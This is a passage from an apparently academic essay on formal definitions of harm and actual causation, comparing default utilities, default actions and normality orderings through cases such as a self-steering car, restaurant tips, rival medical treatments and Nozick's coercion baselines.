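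Setting the default at drowning is harder to defend than it seems, because no outcome in the story is worse than drowning, so nothing could harm Betty. Even someone who held her under the water would not have harmed her. A default of being alive with a broken arm avoids this problem and still implies that Veronica did not harm Betty, but it implies the same about a rescuer who broke Betty's arm out of spite. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, so an evaluator could set a higher one for the spiteful rescuer. But that comes close to deciding the verdict first and then choosing a default to match.

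### The car that steers into the fence

In another of their examples, the verdict on harm depends entirely on which options are listed. An automated car detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the system's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to react. So the car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely.

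Let C = 1 if there is a stationary car, F = 1 if the system steers towards the fence, FH = 1 if the car hits the fence and CH = 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are F = C, FH = F and CH = C ∧ ¬FH. Bob's outcome O, which is also his utility, is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

| | F | FH | CH | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
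| F set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F set to 0, CH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is 1, meaning that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 holds because of the third row. The car did not hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve. H3 fails because of the second row, since doing nothing would actually have left him at 0. The system therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

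Carlson and colleagues say that a very similar case involved no harm. The distinction between harm and strict harm partly satisfies both sides. It also lets the manufacturer admit the harm but argue that the system was right to act as it did, because whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming her, the alternative would have strictly harmed her.

Bob, however, says he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again if the car had alerted him, and he would be unhurt. We represent his claim by adding a third value, F = 2, for alerting the driver. If Bob is right about his driving, F = 2 leads to the better outcome, O = 1, without holding any other variable fixed. H3 then holds, and the system strictly harmed him.

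Both models set the default to 1, but Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options to include. The disagreement is partly factual, about whether Bob could have reacted in time, and partly about who decides which options count. The manufacturer's model has two options because the manufacturer built a system with two options. If an evaluator accepts that list, a company can escape a finding of strict harm by building less capable software. An evaluator who rejects it has to say which options the system should have had. Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly where the two sides disagree, and do not claim to settle the dispute.

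Harm and strict harm rarely differ, so the later work on amounts of harm drops H3. They differ only when there are at least three outcomes, a cause that is not a but-for cause of the better outcome, and an alternative that would have been worse.

But an action can strictly harm someone even when no better option existed. A parent might have to choose which of her two children will live. If she saves the first, we can freeze the fact that the first child lives, switch her choice to the second, and get an outcome in which both live, even though nobody could have brought that outcome about. Switching her choice with nothing frozen gives an outcome that is equally bad for her, which satisfies H3. So the definition implies that her choice strictly harms her, whichever child she saves. Beckers and colleagues accept this result and present it as an advantage over the counterfactual comparative account.

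### How much harm

*Quantifying Harm*, which its authors revised in 2026, turns the conditions into a number. Relative to an alternative that would have led to o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

The total harm of the act is the largest such value over all combinations of alternatives and frozen variables for which the act caused o rather than o′. If no such combination exists, the harm is zero. The min limits the harm to the smaller of two shortfalls, one from the default and one from the better alternative.

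Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so the default utility d is 0.2. The restaurant takes tips only in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby.

| Cash in Alice's wallet | Tip | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | No better tip was possible | 0 |
| $5 | $1 | min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 | 0.04 |
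| $30 | $1 | min(0.2, 0.3) − 0.01 | 0.19 |
| $30 | $20 | min(0.2, 0.3) − 0.2 | 0 |
| $30 | $30 | No better tip was possible | 0 |

If harm were the default utility minus the actual utility, giving the waiter all the cash she has with her would count as Alice harming him by 0.15. The waiter might still complain that she should have brought more, but that complaint is about a different event. If she would have tipped $20 had she brought it, then bringing only $5 harmed him by 0.15. As with Barney's pills, the amount of harm depends on which event we ask about.

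The example also shows that minimising harm differs from maximising utility. The waiter is best off if Alice tips all $30 in her wallet, but any tip of $20 or more does no harm. A system that only minimised harm would have no reason to prefer one of these tips to another.

Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b, which separates adequate outcomes from good ones. Outcomes below d_h can be harms, outcomes above d_b can be benefits, and those in between are neither. In their example, guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a present costing between $15 and $20. A cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits her, and moving from $15 to $20 does neither, even though she may like the $20 present more. An evaluator who uses an interval therefore gives up the identity in the first theorem of Richens and colleagues, which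 divides every difference in expected utility into benefit and harm.

There is a little evidence that people judge outcomes against a default that shifts with the setting. In experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, people chose differently between gambles with the same probabilities and payoffs depending on whether they were told the setting was low-value or high-value. Beckers and colleagues point out that a shifting default would explain this, but that a shifting utility function, the experimenters' own explanation, would explain it equally well.

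The choice of default matters more when harms are added up across people. In one example, Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants, and his organs would save all five. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health. With that default, harvesting Billy's organs harms him, and leaving him alone harms nobody.

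This works only if "current state of health" includes the death that each patient is heading for. If the default for the patients were to stay alive, even in a hospital bed, then leaving Billy alone would harm all five of them and harvesting his organs would harm only him. A sum of harms would favour killing him. So what protects Billy here is the choice of a very low default for the patients. (They suggest another protection, which is to add a penalty when a small or identifiable group bears much more harm than average.)

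### The two treatments again

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 did no harm and treatment 2 harmed 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that the patient is cured, since effective treatments exist, and they compare each option with both of the others. On this basis, they put the harm at 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2.

Under each treatment, 20 of every 100 patients die. The earlier model, with its three independent traits (robustness, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2), divides those deaths as follows.

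| | Would have lived untreated | Would have lived only under the other treatment | Would have died under every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths under treatment 1 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Deaths under treatment 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

If we compare each treatment only with no treatment, we count just the left-hand column and get the earlier figures of 0 and 10. If we allow comparison with every alternative but keep the but-for test, we also count the middle column, and the treatments tie at 16.

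The remaining difference comes from actual causation. Four patients die of treatment 2 who would have died under any option. The treatment killed them before the disease could, much as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. If we freeze the fact that the disease did not kill them and take away the treatment, they live. So treatment 2 caused all 20 deaths among its patients. Under treatment 1, the corresponding four patients die of the disease, and Beckers and colleagues say that there is no event we could freeze to save them. Treatment 1 therefore caused 16 deaths, four fewer than treatment 2, and the difference consists entirely of patients who would have died under any option.

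The default does not explain this gap. With utility 1 for survival and 0 for death, each death that a treatment causes counts as a harm of min(d, 1) − 0, which equals d for any default d between 0 and 1. The expected harms are therefore 0.16d and 0.20d. A default of 1 gives the published figures, a default of 0.5 gives 0.08 and 0.10, and the ratio is always four to five. Beckers and colleagues criticize the earlier analysis partly for choosing no treatment as the default, but with two outcomes, a single default utility only sets the scale of the harms. The new figures come from the wider list of alternatives and the different notion of cause.

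A default that varies from patient to patient makes a difference. Suppose each patient's default is how she would have fared untreated, which is 1 for robust patients and 0 for everyone else. No robust patients die under treatment 1, so its harm is 0, but 10 die under treatment 2, so its harm is 0.10. Richens and colleagues give the same figures.

The new method does deal with the hospital that treats nobody. Of the 50 untreated patients who die, 46 would have survived under at least one of the treatments, so withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.46 when the default is a cure. But it is not obvious why the default for these patients should be a cure when the default for the five people who need transplants was death, since transplants would be effective too. Presumably the difference is that nobody owes the five Billy's organs, which is a judgement about entitlement.

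### Harm in hindsight

Richens and colleagues reject the figure of 0.16 for treatment 1 because it is not based on the usual comparison with untreated patients. They argue that if treatment 2 would have suited a patient better, treatment 1 was less beneficial for her, but not harmful for that reason.

They also explain the figure. In simple cases with one action and one outcome, the rival definition amounts to their own with two changes: the default action becomes whichever alternative would have been best for that patient, and a patient who ends up at or above d is not harmed. They accept that this might be the right standard for a doctor who could see each patient's hidden traits. Real doctors can't, so the rival definition counts 16 of the deaths under treatment 1 as harm because the doctor lacked information that nobody had.

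Oddly, adding an option can raise the harm of an act but never lower it, because the formula takes the largest shortfall over all the alternatives. If a new drug could save the four patients whom neither treatment can save, the harm of treatment 1 would rise from 0.16 to 0.20, even though its effects on patients would be the same.

### The drowning soldier

Another objection concerns the freezing of variables. A soldier is drowning, and his officer on the bank has a responsibility to help him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues think the officer clearly did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way.

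On the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting the rescue. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, the soldier lives. H3 does not rule out this verdict, because a rescue attempt would in fact have led to an equally bad outcome, and equally bad is enough for strict harm. Lowering the default until death is not below it would avoid the verdict, but it would also imply that the sharpshooter who killed the soldier did him no harm.

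Beckers and colleagues treat this as a more complicated version of the example in which one of an officer's two soldiers is a spy. They set it aside because they consider it a known difficulty for definitions of causation, not one specific to harm. That is reasonable, but until the problem about causation is solved, anyone who applies the definition of harm will get the wrong verdict on the officer.

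The same manoeuvre could change their figures for the two treatments. They do not spell out the causal model behind the claim that nothing could be frozen to save the last four patients under treatment 1. Suppose treatment 2 clears the disease in everybody but also sets off a fatal reaction in people with the allergy. If we freeze the fact that a patient given treatment 1 had no such reaction, and switch her to treatment 2, she lives. Treatment 1 then causes all 20 of its deaths, and the treatments tie at 0.20. If treatment 2 instead has no effect on the disease in allergic patients, freezing the absence of a reaction does not save her, and the figure remains 0.16. The original description is only that treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, which fits both models.

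### Robberies, refunds and blame

Richens and colleagues also add a robber to the golf clubs story. Eve plans to rob Robin but will not dare to if he is holding a golf club. Batman, who knows nothing about this, keeps his clubs, and Eve robs Robin. For Eve to have harmed Robin, his default level of wellbeing must be higher than his level when robbed. But then H1 and H2 also hold for Batman, because giving Robin the clubs would have prevented the robbery, so Batman harmed Robin too. Richens and colleagues regard Batman's keeping the clubs as another failure to benefit. If keeping the clubs is the default action, Batman does no harm, whatever Eve does.

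Beckers and colleagues stand by the verdict. They argue that causing someone to be robbed differs from causing him not to have golf clubs, and that Batman is not to blame. They treat harm as morally neutral because forest fires also harm people, and a definition that covers both fires and human actions cannot include blame. They suspect that their critics' intuitions are about blame and responsibility rather than harm.

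The reply is consistent, and it resembles Hanna's view of the original story. It also shows how the two kinds of default differ. A default utility is set for the victim, so every cause of his being below it is a harm if he would have been better off without that cause. A default action is set for the agent, so it can excuse Batman without excusing Eve. Someone who wanted to write a rule against harming people, rather than just describe who was harmed, would have to add that excuse to the default-utility account.

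In another case, Alice hacks into Bob's credit card and steals some money, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob starts with $1 and ends with $1. If his default is $1, H1 fails and the theft did not harm him. For a theft of K dollars to count as a harm of K, his default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, which is more than Bob ever had and depends on how much Alice stole. Richens and colleagues say that stealing harms the victim whether or not somebody else reimburses him. Beckers and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if harm is a moral notion close to blame, and that Bob has not been harmed if he gets his money back and never learns of the theft.

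That is believable for Bob, but less so for a practice that injures many people whom a public fund then compensates in full. On this definition, the practice harms nobody who ends up at the default level. An evaluator could avoid this result by including in the outcome what each person went through before being compensated, but a loss that left no trace would still not count.

Even if we treat harm as morally neutral, we still need moral judgement. The same equations model the theft of one of Bob's two dollars and the shooting that spares him torture. If Bob's default is to keep what he has (his two dollars or his life), both acts harm him and neither strictly harms him. To say that the theft harms Bob and the shooting does not, we could lower his default in the shooting case to a painless death. The difference between the two defaults, like the choice of causal paths, would then come from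 outside the model.

### Is a default just a line below which life is bad?

Richens and colleagues have a more general worry that a default utility resembles the old idea that harm consists in causing an intrinsically bad state, such as pain or disability. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the theft is arguably a harm, although having half a jackpot is hardly a bad state. They themselves note that the default varies from case to case, which largely answers the objection. If we set the winner's default at the full jackpot, the theft counts as a harm.

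But the default has risen a long way in a short time, because she won and the money became hers. The day before the draw, half a jackpot would have put her far above it. Richens and colleagues complain that it can be hard to choose a default utility in advance, except by picking whichever one gives the desired answer. Beckers and colleagues make a similar complaint about default actions, which they think have little purpose if any action can serve as the default. They regard it as a strength of their own definition that people can disagree about the default, and they offer no general method for choosing one.

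## Normal and abnormal events in the definition of causation

Theorists of causation had been arguing about defaults for some fifteen years when Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues used them in definitions of harm. The theorists of causation needed defaults partly because of the problem of omissions. Suppose some flowers die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, so both failures to water are but-for causes of the flowers' death, as is everyone else's. Yet people blame only the gardener.

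Batman's keeping his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin is also an omission, and it seems more like the Queen's failure to water the flowers than the gardener's. Philosophers of harm discussed such cases as failures to benefit, but they stated their definitions in words. The difficulty of telling these omissions apart was easier to see in theories of causation, which already used equations.

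*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) gives a case in which a definition of causation that uses only the equations goes wrong. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Let N = 1 if the assassin holds back, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and V = 1 if the victim survives. Then V = max(N, B), which is also the equation for a forest that burns if either lightning or a match reaches it. The match is part of a cause of the fire, so such a definition must also count the antidote as part of a cause of the survival, although there was no poison to neutralise.

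Hall (2007) argued in *Structural equations and causation* that structural equations fail to distinguish an object or system's default states from deviations. Hitchcock similarly takes a default to be the way a system develops if nothing disturbs it, as a moving body in Newtonian mechanics keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line. In 2008 Halpern ranked whole situations instead, and he and Hitchcock later developed the ranking into the version most people now discuss.

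### The ordering and the rule

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) define a world as an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable. A world need not obey the model's equations, so there is a world in which lightning strikes, a match drops and the forest doesn't burn. An extended causal model is an ordinary causal model plus a normality ordering, written ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″.

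The ordering is partial, so some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, meaning that the modeller declines both to rank one above the other and to call them equally normal. Halpern's 2008 version ranked every world on a single scale, which made every pair comparable.

The modeller orders worlds by normality, starting with a decision about which value of each variable is typical. "Typical" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. A world s is more normal than a world s′ if some variables have more typical values in s and none has a less typical value. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Variables normally follow their equations, so an ordinary consequence of a typical event is itself typical.

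The ordering then restricts the search for causes. X = x is a cause of an outcome only if some change to X, perhaps with other variables frozen, would have removed the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock call the world that shows this a witness, and they require

s(X ← x′, W ← w) ⪰ s(actual)

The witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened, so a witness that is incomparable with the actual world does not count. This rule formalizes the psychologists Kahneman and Miller's observation that people imagine an outcome away by changing something exceptional about the events that led to it, rather than something routine. The rule does not change the equations, so it does not affect what would have happened if things had been different. Halpern and Hitchcock add it to an earlier definition of actual cause, but it works the same way with the modified definition.

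In the flower example, let G = 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, Q = 1 if the Queen does, and D = 1 if the flowers die, with D = ¬G ∧ ¬Q. Watering is the gardener's job, so the typical value of G is 1. The typical value of Q is 0.

| World | G | Q | D | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| The gardener waters | 1 | 0 | 0 | More normal |
| The Queen waters | 0 | 1 | 0 | Less normal |

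The gardener's omission is a cause because it has an admissible witness, whereas the Queen's omission is not a cause because its only witness is inadmissible. If the owner had dismissed the gardener a month earlier, the typical value of G would be 0 and the gardener's omission would not be a cause either.

Philosophers disagree about whether omissions count as causes, and Halpern and Hitchcock claim that their framework can represent each side. In their example, flowers die in hot weather after a neighbour does not water them. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbour had watered them.

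| View of omissions | Held by | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Beebee, Moore | Cool weather ≻ what happened ≻ neighbour waters |
| Causes of a secondary kind | Dowe, Hall | Cool weather ≻ neighbour waters ⪰ what happened |
| Always causes | Lewis, Schaffer | The worlds with cool weather and with watering are about equally normal, and neither is less normal than what happened |
| Causes if someone should have acted | McGrath | Neighbour waters ⪰ what happened only if she had a duty, or others could reasonably expect her to do it |

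The table shows how flexible the framework is, but some of these attributions are doubtful. Fischer (2021), in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, points out that Moore is unlikely to think that absences are generally more normal than events, since living people breathe more often than they don't. Moore's view is about what kinds of things can be causes, and someone could hold it without having any opinion about normality.

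### The officer, the loyal soldier and the spy

The ordering also deals with the case of an officer who commands one loyal soldier and one spy. The loyal soldier shoots if the officer gives the order, the spy shoots if the officer doesn't, and the victim dies if either shoots. Beckers and colleagues mention that a norm against giving the order could separate the two versions of the story, but they do not develop this idea.

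| | Order | Loyal soldier shoots | Spy shoots | Victim dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order given | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Witness: no order, spy held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No order given | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness: order, loyal soldier held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a normality ordering, the officer causes the death whether or not he gives the order. Treating orders to shoot and shots as atypical gives verdicts that sound right. If he gives the order, the witness has one fewer order and one fewer shot than the actual world, so it is more normal and the order is a cause. If he gives no order, the witness lacks the spy's shot but contains an order to shoot, so the two worlds are incomparable in normality and his silence is not a cause.

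These verdicts depend heavily on what is treated as typical, though. If orders to shoot are routine in this army while shots remain atypical, the verdicts reverse, so the officer's silence counts as a cause of the death and his order does not.

The normality ordering also does not help with the drowning soldier, whom a sharpshooter will kill whether or not his officer attempts a rescue. The officer has a responsibility to help, so attempting a rescue is typical. In the witness, he attempts it and neither sharpshooter fires, which is more normal in every respect than what happened. The officer's staying on the bank therefore still counts as a cause of the death, and the counterexample from Richens and colleagues stands.

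### Better and worse causes

An outcome usually has many causes, but people asked for the cause tend to name one. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that they name the one with the most normal witness. If a cause has several witnesses, its grade depends on the most normal of them. Striking a match in a room and the presence of oxygen are both but-for causes of a fire, but a room without oxygen is very abnormal, so people tend to name the match. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally empty of air, the oxygen becomes a good candidate for the cause.

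Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Knobe and Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, none is left, and the receptionist cannot write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.2 for the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 for the claim that the assistant did, although the problem depended equally on both of them. The witness for the professor's action, in which he takes no pen and the assistant takes one, is more normal than the witness for the assistant's.

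Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap between the professor (4.05) and the assistant (2.51). Since 4 is the midpoint, participants on average barely agreed that even the professor was a cause. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though nothing about the assistant had changed. Halpern and Hitchcock take such shifts as a sign that people judge causes comparatively, which a graded definition can represent, unlike a yes-or-no one.

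Lawyers make similar comparisons. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, the law treats Anne as a cause of the fire, but not if Bob throws the cigarette maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness as less atypical than negligence, and negligence as less atypical than malice, so Anne's negligence has a better witness than Bob's carelessness but a worse one than his malice. This matches the direction of the legal judgments, but in their model Anne is still a cause when Bob acts maliciously, only a weaker one. A court that has to decide whether she was a cause would still need a cutoff, which the ordering doesn't provide.

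### The case against defaults

In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) think that this is a mistake. By Fischer's account, they hold that when two stories with the same equations seem to differ, we should suspect that one of the models is bad. Modellers already accept that a variable should not have values that nobody would take seriously. Nobody would take seriously the Queen's arriving with a watering can, so Q should not be in the model. Without Q, D = ¬G, and the gardener is the only person left to blame.

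Halpern and Hitchcock come close to conceding the point in the antidote case. They can exclude the antidote as a cause by calling its witness incomparable with what happened, but they add in a note that another method is arguably preferable. This method adds a variable for whether any poison is neutralised, so that the victim survives if the assassin holds back or if the antidote neutralises poison. No poison was neutralised, and if we hold that fact fixed, the assassin's holding back is by itself a cause of the survival. The antidote is then no longer a cause, and we have not had to appeal to what is normal.

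Blanchard and Schaffer also complain that defaults are close to a free parameter, which "gives the theorist leeway to hand-write the result she wants". Another of Hitchcock's cases suggests that this complaint has some merit. Two bodyguards stage a fake rescue. One adds an antidote to a drink, and the other adds poison only because the antidote is already there. Most people deny that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern and Hitchcock first consider the obvious ordering, in which adding poison and adding antidote are both atypical, but it gives the wrong answer. They then argue that the modeller should rank the ways in which the second bodyguard's act might depend on the first's, which gives the right answer. Their reasoning is sensible, but I doubt they would have looked for this ranking if the obvious ordering had worked.

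Blanchard and Schaffer think that people's concept of cause has no norms in it, and that in the pen case disapproval biases how they apply it. The ratings cannot settle this, since people with a norm-laden concept would also blame the professor. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the objectivity lies in the equations, which their companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), describes as the objective core of causation. They think norms belong in claims about particular causes, because people use those claims to pick out what to change or whom to hold responsible. They add that people can give reasons for and against a choice of defaults, as a lawyer would have to in court.

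Fischer gives the best reply I know of to the argument from better models. Whether a possibility is worth taking seriously depends on much the same ideas of normality that the defaults were meant to express. Someone who believes that watering is the Queen's job, and that the gardener must not touch the flowers, will build a model that includes Q and leaves out G, so her odd view affects the equations as well as the verdict. If views about normality have to come in somewhere, it is better to keep them in a separate part of the model where other people can see and dispute them. Fischer accepts the criticism of using defaults to solve the problem of matching equations, but defends them because they let two people who disagree about causes find out whether they disagree about facts or about norms.

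The method that removed the Queen doesn't work for the harm examples. It isn't ridiculous that Batman might give Robin his golf clubs, since he was about to do it, or that someone might tip a European waiter. Any reasonable model includes both possibilities, so the golf clubs and the American tip still have the same equations. In earlier work Schaffer argued that contrasts can replace defaults, because causal claims have the form "this rather than that". But condition H2 in the definition by Beckers and colleagues is already contrastive, and it holds for both Robin and the waiter. Context might supply a different contrast in each story, but then the choice of contrast contains the same information as a default.

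### The ordering compared with a default utility

Either a default utility or a normality ordering can avoid the verdict that Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs. With a default utility, H1 fails because Robin is at his default level. With the ordering, we drop the default utility and say that an act harms someone if it causes a worse outcome for her than some alternative, where the definition of causation includes the normality rule. The only witness is the world in which Batman gives the clubs away. An unprompted present is less typical than no present, so the witness is inadmissible and there is no harm.

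If Robin is the regular caddy, giving becomes the typical act and the witness becomes admissible. The normality ordering and the default utility then both imply that Batman harms Robin.

The normality ordering removes alternatives from the comparison, whereas a default utility sets a threshold on outcomes. In the robbery that Batman's clubs would have prevented, a default utility implies that Batman harmed Robin. Under the ordering, Batman's keeping the clubs did not cause the robbery, because giving them away is still less typical. The robber's decision did cause it, since not robbing people is typical. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict using a default action.

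The ordering also has the main weakness of a default action. When a standard medicine sets off a rare allergic reaction, not prescribing it would have been less typical, so under the ordering the prescription is not a cause of the reaction and the doctor did no harm. An anonymous referee of *Graded Causation and Defaults* worried that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never count as a cause.

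The devices can also disagree in the other direction. The following case is invented for comparison. Nora's aunt posts her a cheque for $500 as a surprise, and a postal worker steals it. Nora never learns that the cheque existed. Let A = 1 if the aunt posts the cheque, T = 1 if the worker steals it and O = 1 if Nora gets the money, so that O = A ∧ ¬T. In the actual case, A = 1, T = 1 and O = 0. Nora's utility is 1 with the money and 0 without it.

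- With the ordering, the witness is the world in which the worker leaves the cheque alone. It is more normal than what happened, so the theft caused Nora to go without the money, and it harmed her.
- With a default utility, the natural default is 0, for the same reason as Robin's. Nora had no expectation of any money. Her actual utility is 0, so H1 fails and the theft did not harm her.

An evaluator who wants the theft to count as harm can raise Nora's default to 1, on the grounds that the cheque was hers once her aunt had posted it. This judgement about property closely resembles the one that makes the theft abnormal.

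The ordering also doesn't measure amounts of harm. In the restaurant example, Alice has $30 in cash and tips $1 when custom calls for $20. A $1 tip is so abnormal that a $30 tip is plausibly at least as normal, so the rule admits the $30 tip as an alternative. The harm would then be 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29, even though the waiter could expect only $20. The default utility caps the harm at 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19.

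### Whether using both counts a norm twice

Someone who likes the default utility but wants the right verdict on the officer and his spy may have to add the normality rule to H2. The custom that nobody owes presents would then be used twice in the golf clubs case, once to set Robin's default and once to rank the worlds.

In that case the repetition has no effect, because harm requires both H1 and H2, and Batman's choice already fails H1. The repetition doesn't make a harm larger either, because the grades of causation only rank causes and give no number to multiply by a loss of utility. Turning the grades into weights would count the norm twice in measuring the harm. A theft would then be worse both because the victim's default is higher and because the thief is a better cause.

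The repetition causes trouble when a norm changes. If Robin becomes the regular caddy and the evaluator raises Robin's default but forgets to revise the ordering, Batman still counts as doing Robin no harm. Adding the ordering also brings back the verdict that the doctor who prescribed the standard medicine did no harm, and that verdict was a large part of the reason for preferring a default utility.

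It would probably be better to divide the norms between the default utility and the normality ordering. The default utility could cover norms about how well off the victim is entitled to be, and the ordering could cover other rules of conduct, such as the rule against ordering a killing. Tipping is awkward because the custom applies to both what the customer should do and what the waiter can expect, but it fits better in the default utility because that also determines the amount of harm.

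A normality ordering used to judge harm cannot include the norm "do not harm people", because we would need to know what someone caused before we could tell whether they broke it. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about their pens example. The department's policy specifies who may take the pens, so we can tell that the professor broke the rule before we ask what he caused. If the rule were "don't cause problems", we would need to know the causes first. An evaluator therefore has to build the ordering from more specific rules, like who may take the pens and whose job it is to water the flowers.

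## Whether the default should be what usually happens or what is owed

Halpern and Hitchcock use "typical" both for what usually happens and for what ought to happen. The philosopher Robert Nozick had found the same ambiguity in "expected" in his 1969 essay "Coercion", which tries to distinguish threats from offers. The ambiguity also affects definitions of harm that use a default, because they too compare a person's situation with a baseline.

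The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion introduces baselines by comparing a robber who demands "your money or your life" with a company that in effect makes the same demand when it sells a life-saving drug. On Nozick's account, a threat would leave its recipient worse off than the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer would not. The test compares this baseline with whichever outcome the recipient likes less. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so a travel agent who asks for payment is making an offer.

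Nozick's best-known case separates the two meanings of "expected", predicted and morally required. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some disagreeable task. This is an offer if the baseline is the predicted beating, but a threat if the baseline is the morally required absence of a beating. Nozick thinks it is a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. We may suppose that the dealer morally should supply nothing, so even the harsher deal is an offer against the moral baseline. Here Nozick uses the predicted baseline and calls the deal a threat.

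In such conflicts, he uses the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, and the addict prefers the predicted one. Applied to harm, this rule would set a person's default at the higher of the level she could predict and the level others owe her.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* lists what the recipient wants as a third possible baseline, since a robber's victim also wants to keep her money. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the other two baselines diverge, and proposed that they should set the baseline in every case. The encyclopedia's entry replies that workers would like to get paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's proposal an employer who threatened to fire a shirker would be coercing him. Applied to harm, the proposal brings back the original difficulty. If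 Robin's default is the outcome he would like best, then any outcome worse than some alternative is also below his default. H1 (the actual outcome is below the default) then follows from H2 (the act caused this outcome rather than a better one), and Batman would harm Robin by keeping his own golf clubs.

### Forms of each default

A statistical default can take three main forms. It can be the level that people in a similar position usually reach, such as the tip most waiters get. It can also be the person's own earlier level, or the level someone could have predicted for her from what was known at the time.

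A normative default can rest on rights and promises, as when a shop owes a customer the goods he has paid for, or on a professional duty, such as a lifeguard's duty to rescue swimmers. It can also rest on a standard of care, which sets how carefully someone must act if she acts at all. A surgeon may have no duty to operate on a particular patient, but if she does operate she must use clean instruments. What is owed can overlap here with what usually happens, since hospitals and courts often base the standard of care on what competent doctors usually do.

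The definitions of harm use both kinds of default. Beckers and colleagues base the American waiter's default on what happens. In Robin's case, they say that nothing in the story suggests he is "entitled to expect golf clubs", a phrase that combines the two meanings Nozick separated. Richens and colleagues justify Robin's default by saying that Batman has no ethical obligation to give him clubs.

Three variations on the golf clubs story separate the defaults. In the first, Robin, the caddy, has received clubs every season without being promised them, but receives none this year. In the second, a customer has paid in advance for a set of clubs and the clerk refuses to hand them over. In the third, a passer-by with no duty to help does not throw a rope to a drowning stranger, in a town where passers-by nearly always do. The table assumes that H2 holds in every case.

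| Case | Default is what usually happens | Default is the person's own earlier level | Default is what others owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy gets no clubs | Harm | No harm | No harm, unless the years of gifts amount to a promise |
| Customer of an honest shop gets no clubs | Harm | Harm, compared with before he paid | Harm |
| Customer gets no clubs from a shop that cheats nine customers in ten | No harm | Harm, compared with before he paid | Harm |
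| Stranger drowns | Harm | Harm, compared with before he fell in | No harm |

Every column has at least one entry that many people would dispute. In the first column, the clerk in the dishonest shop does not count as causing harm, but only because his employer cheats so many other people. In the last column, the passer-by does not count as causing harm, which may sound right as a matter of law but wrong as a description of what happened to the stranger.

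Under Nozick's rule, all four rows would be cases of harm, because the victim always prefers the higher default. The rule is consistent, but it does not excuse an agent who owed nothing if the victim was used to getting something.

The drowning stranger case also shows a problem with putting entitlements into a default utility. Suppose a lifeguard is on duty and also does nothing. The stranger is now entitled to a rescue, so his default is to be alive, and H1 holds. H2 holds for both the lifeguard and the passer-by, because the rope would have saved the stranger. So the passer-by counts as harming the stranger only if a negligent lifeguard is present, although the passer-by's own duties are the same either way. This happens because entitlements hold against particular people, while a default utility is a single number for the victim. An evaluator could fix this by giving the stranger a separate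 default for each agent, but that would bring back part of the default action.

### The attractions of a statistical default

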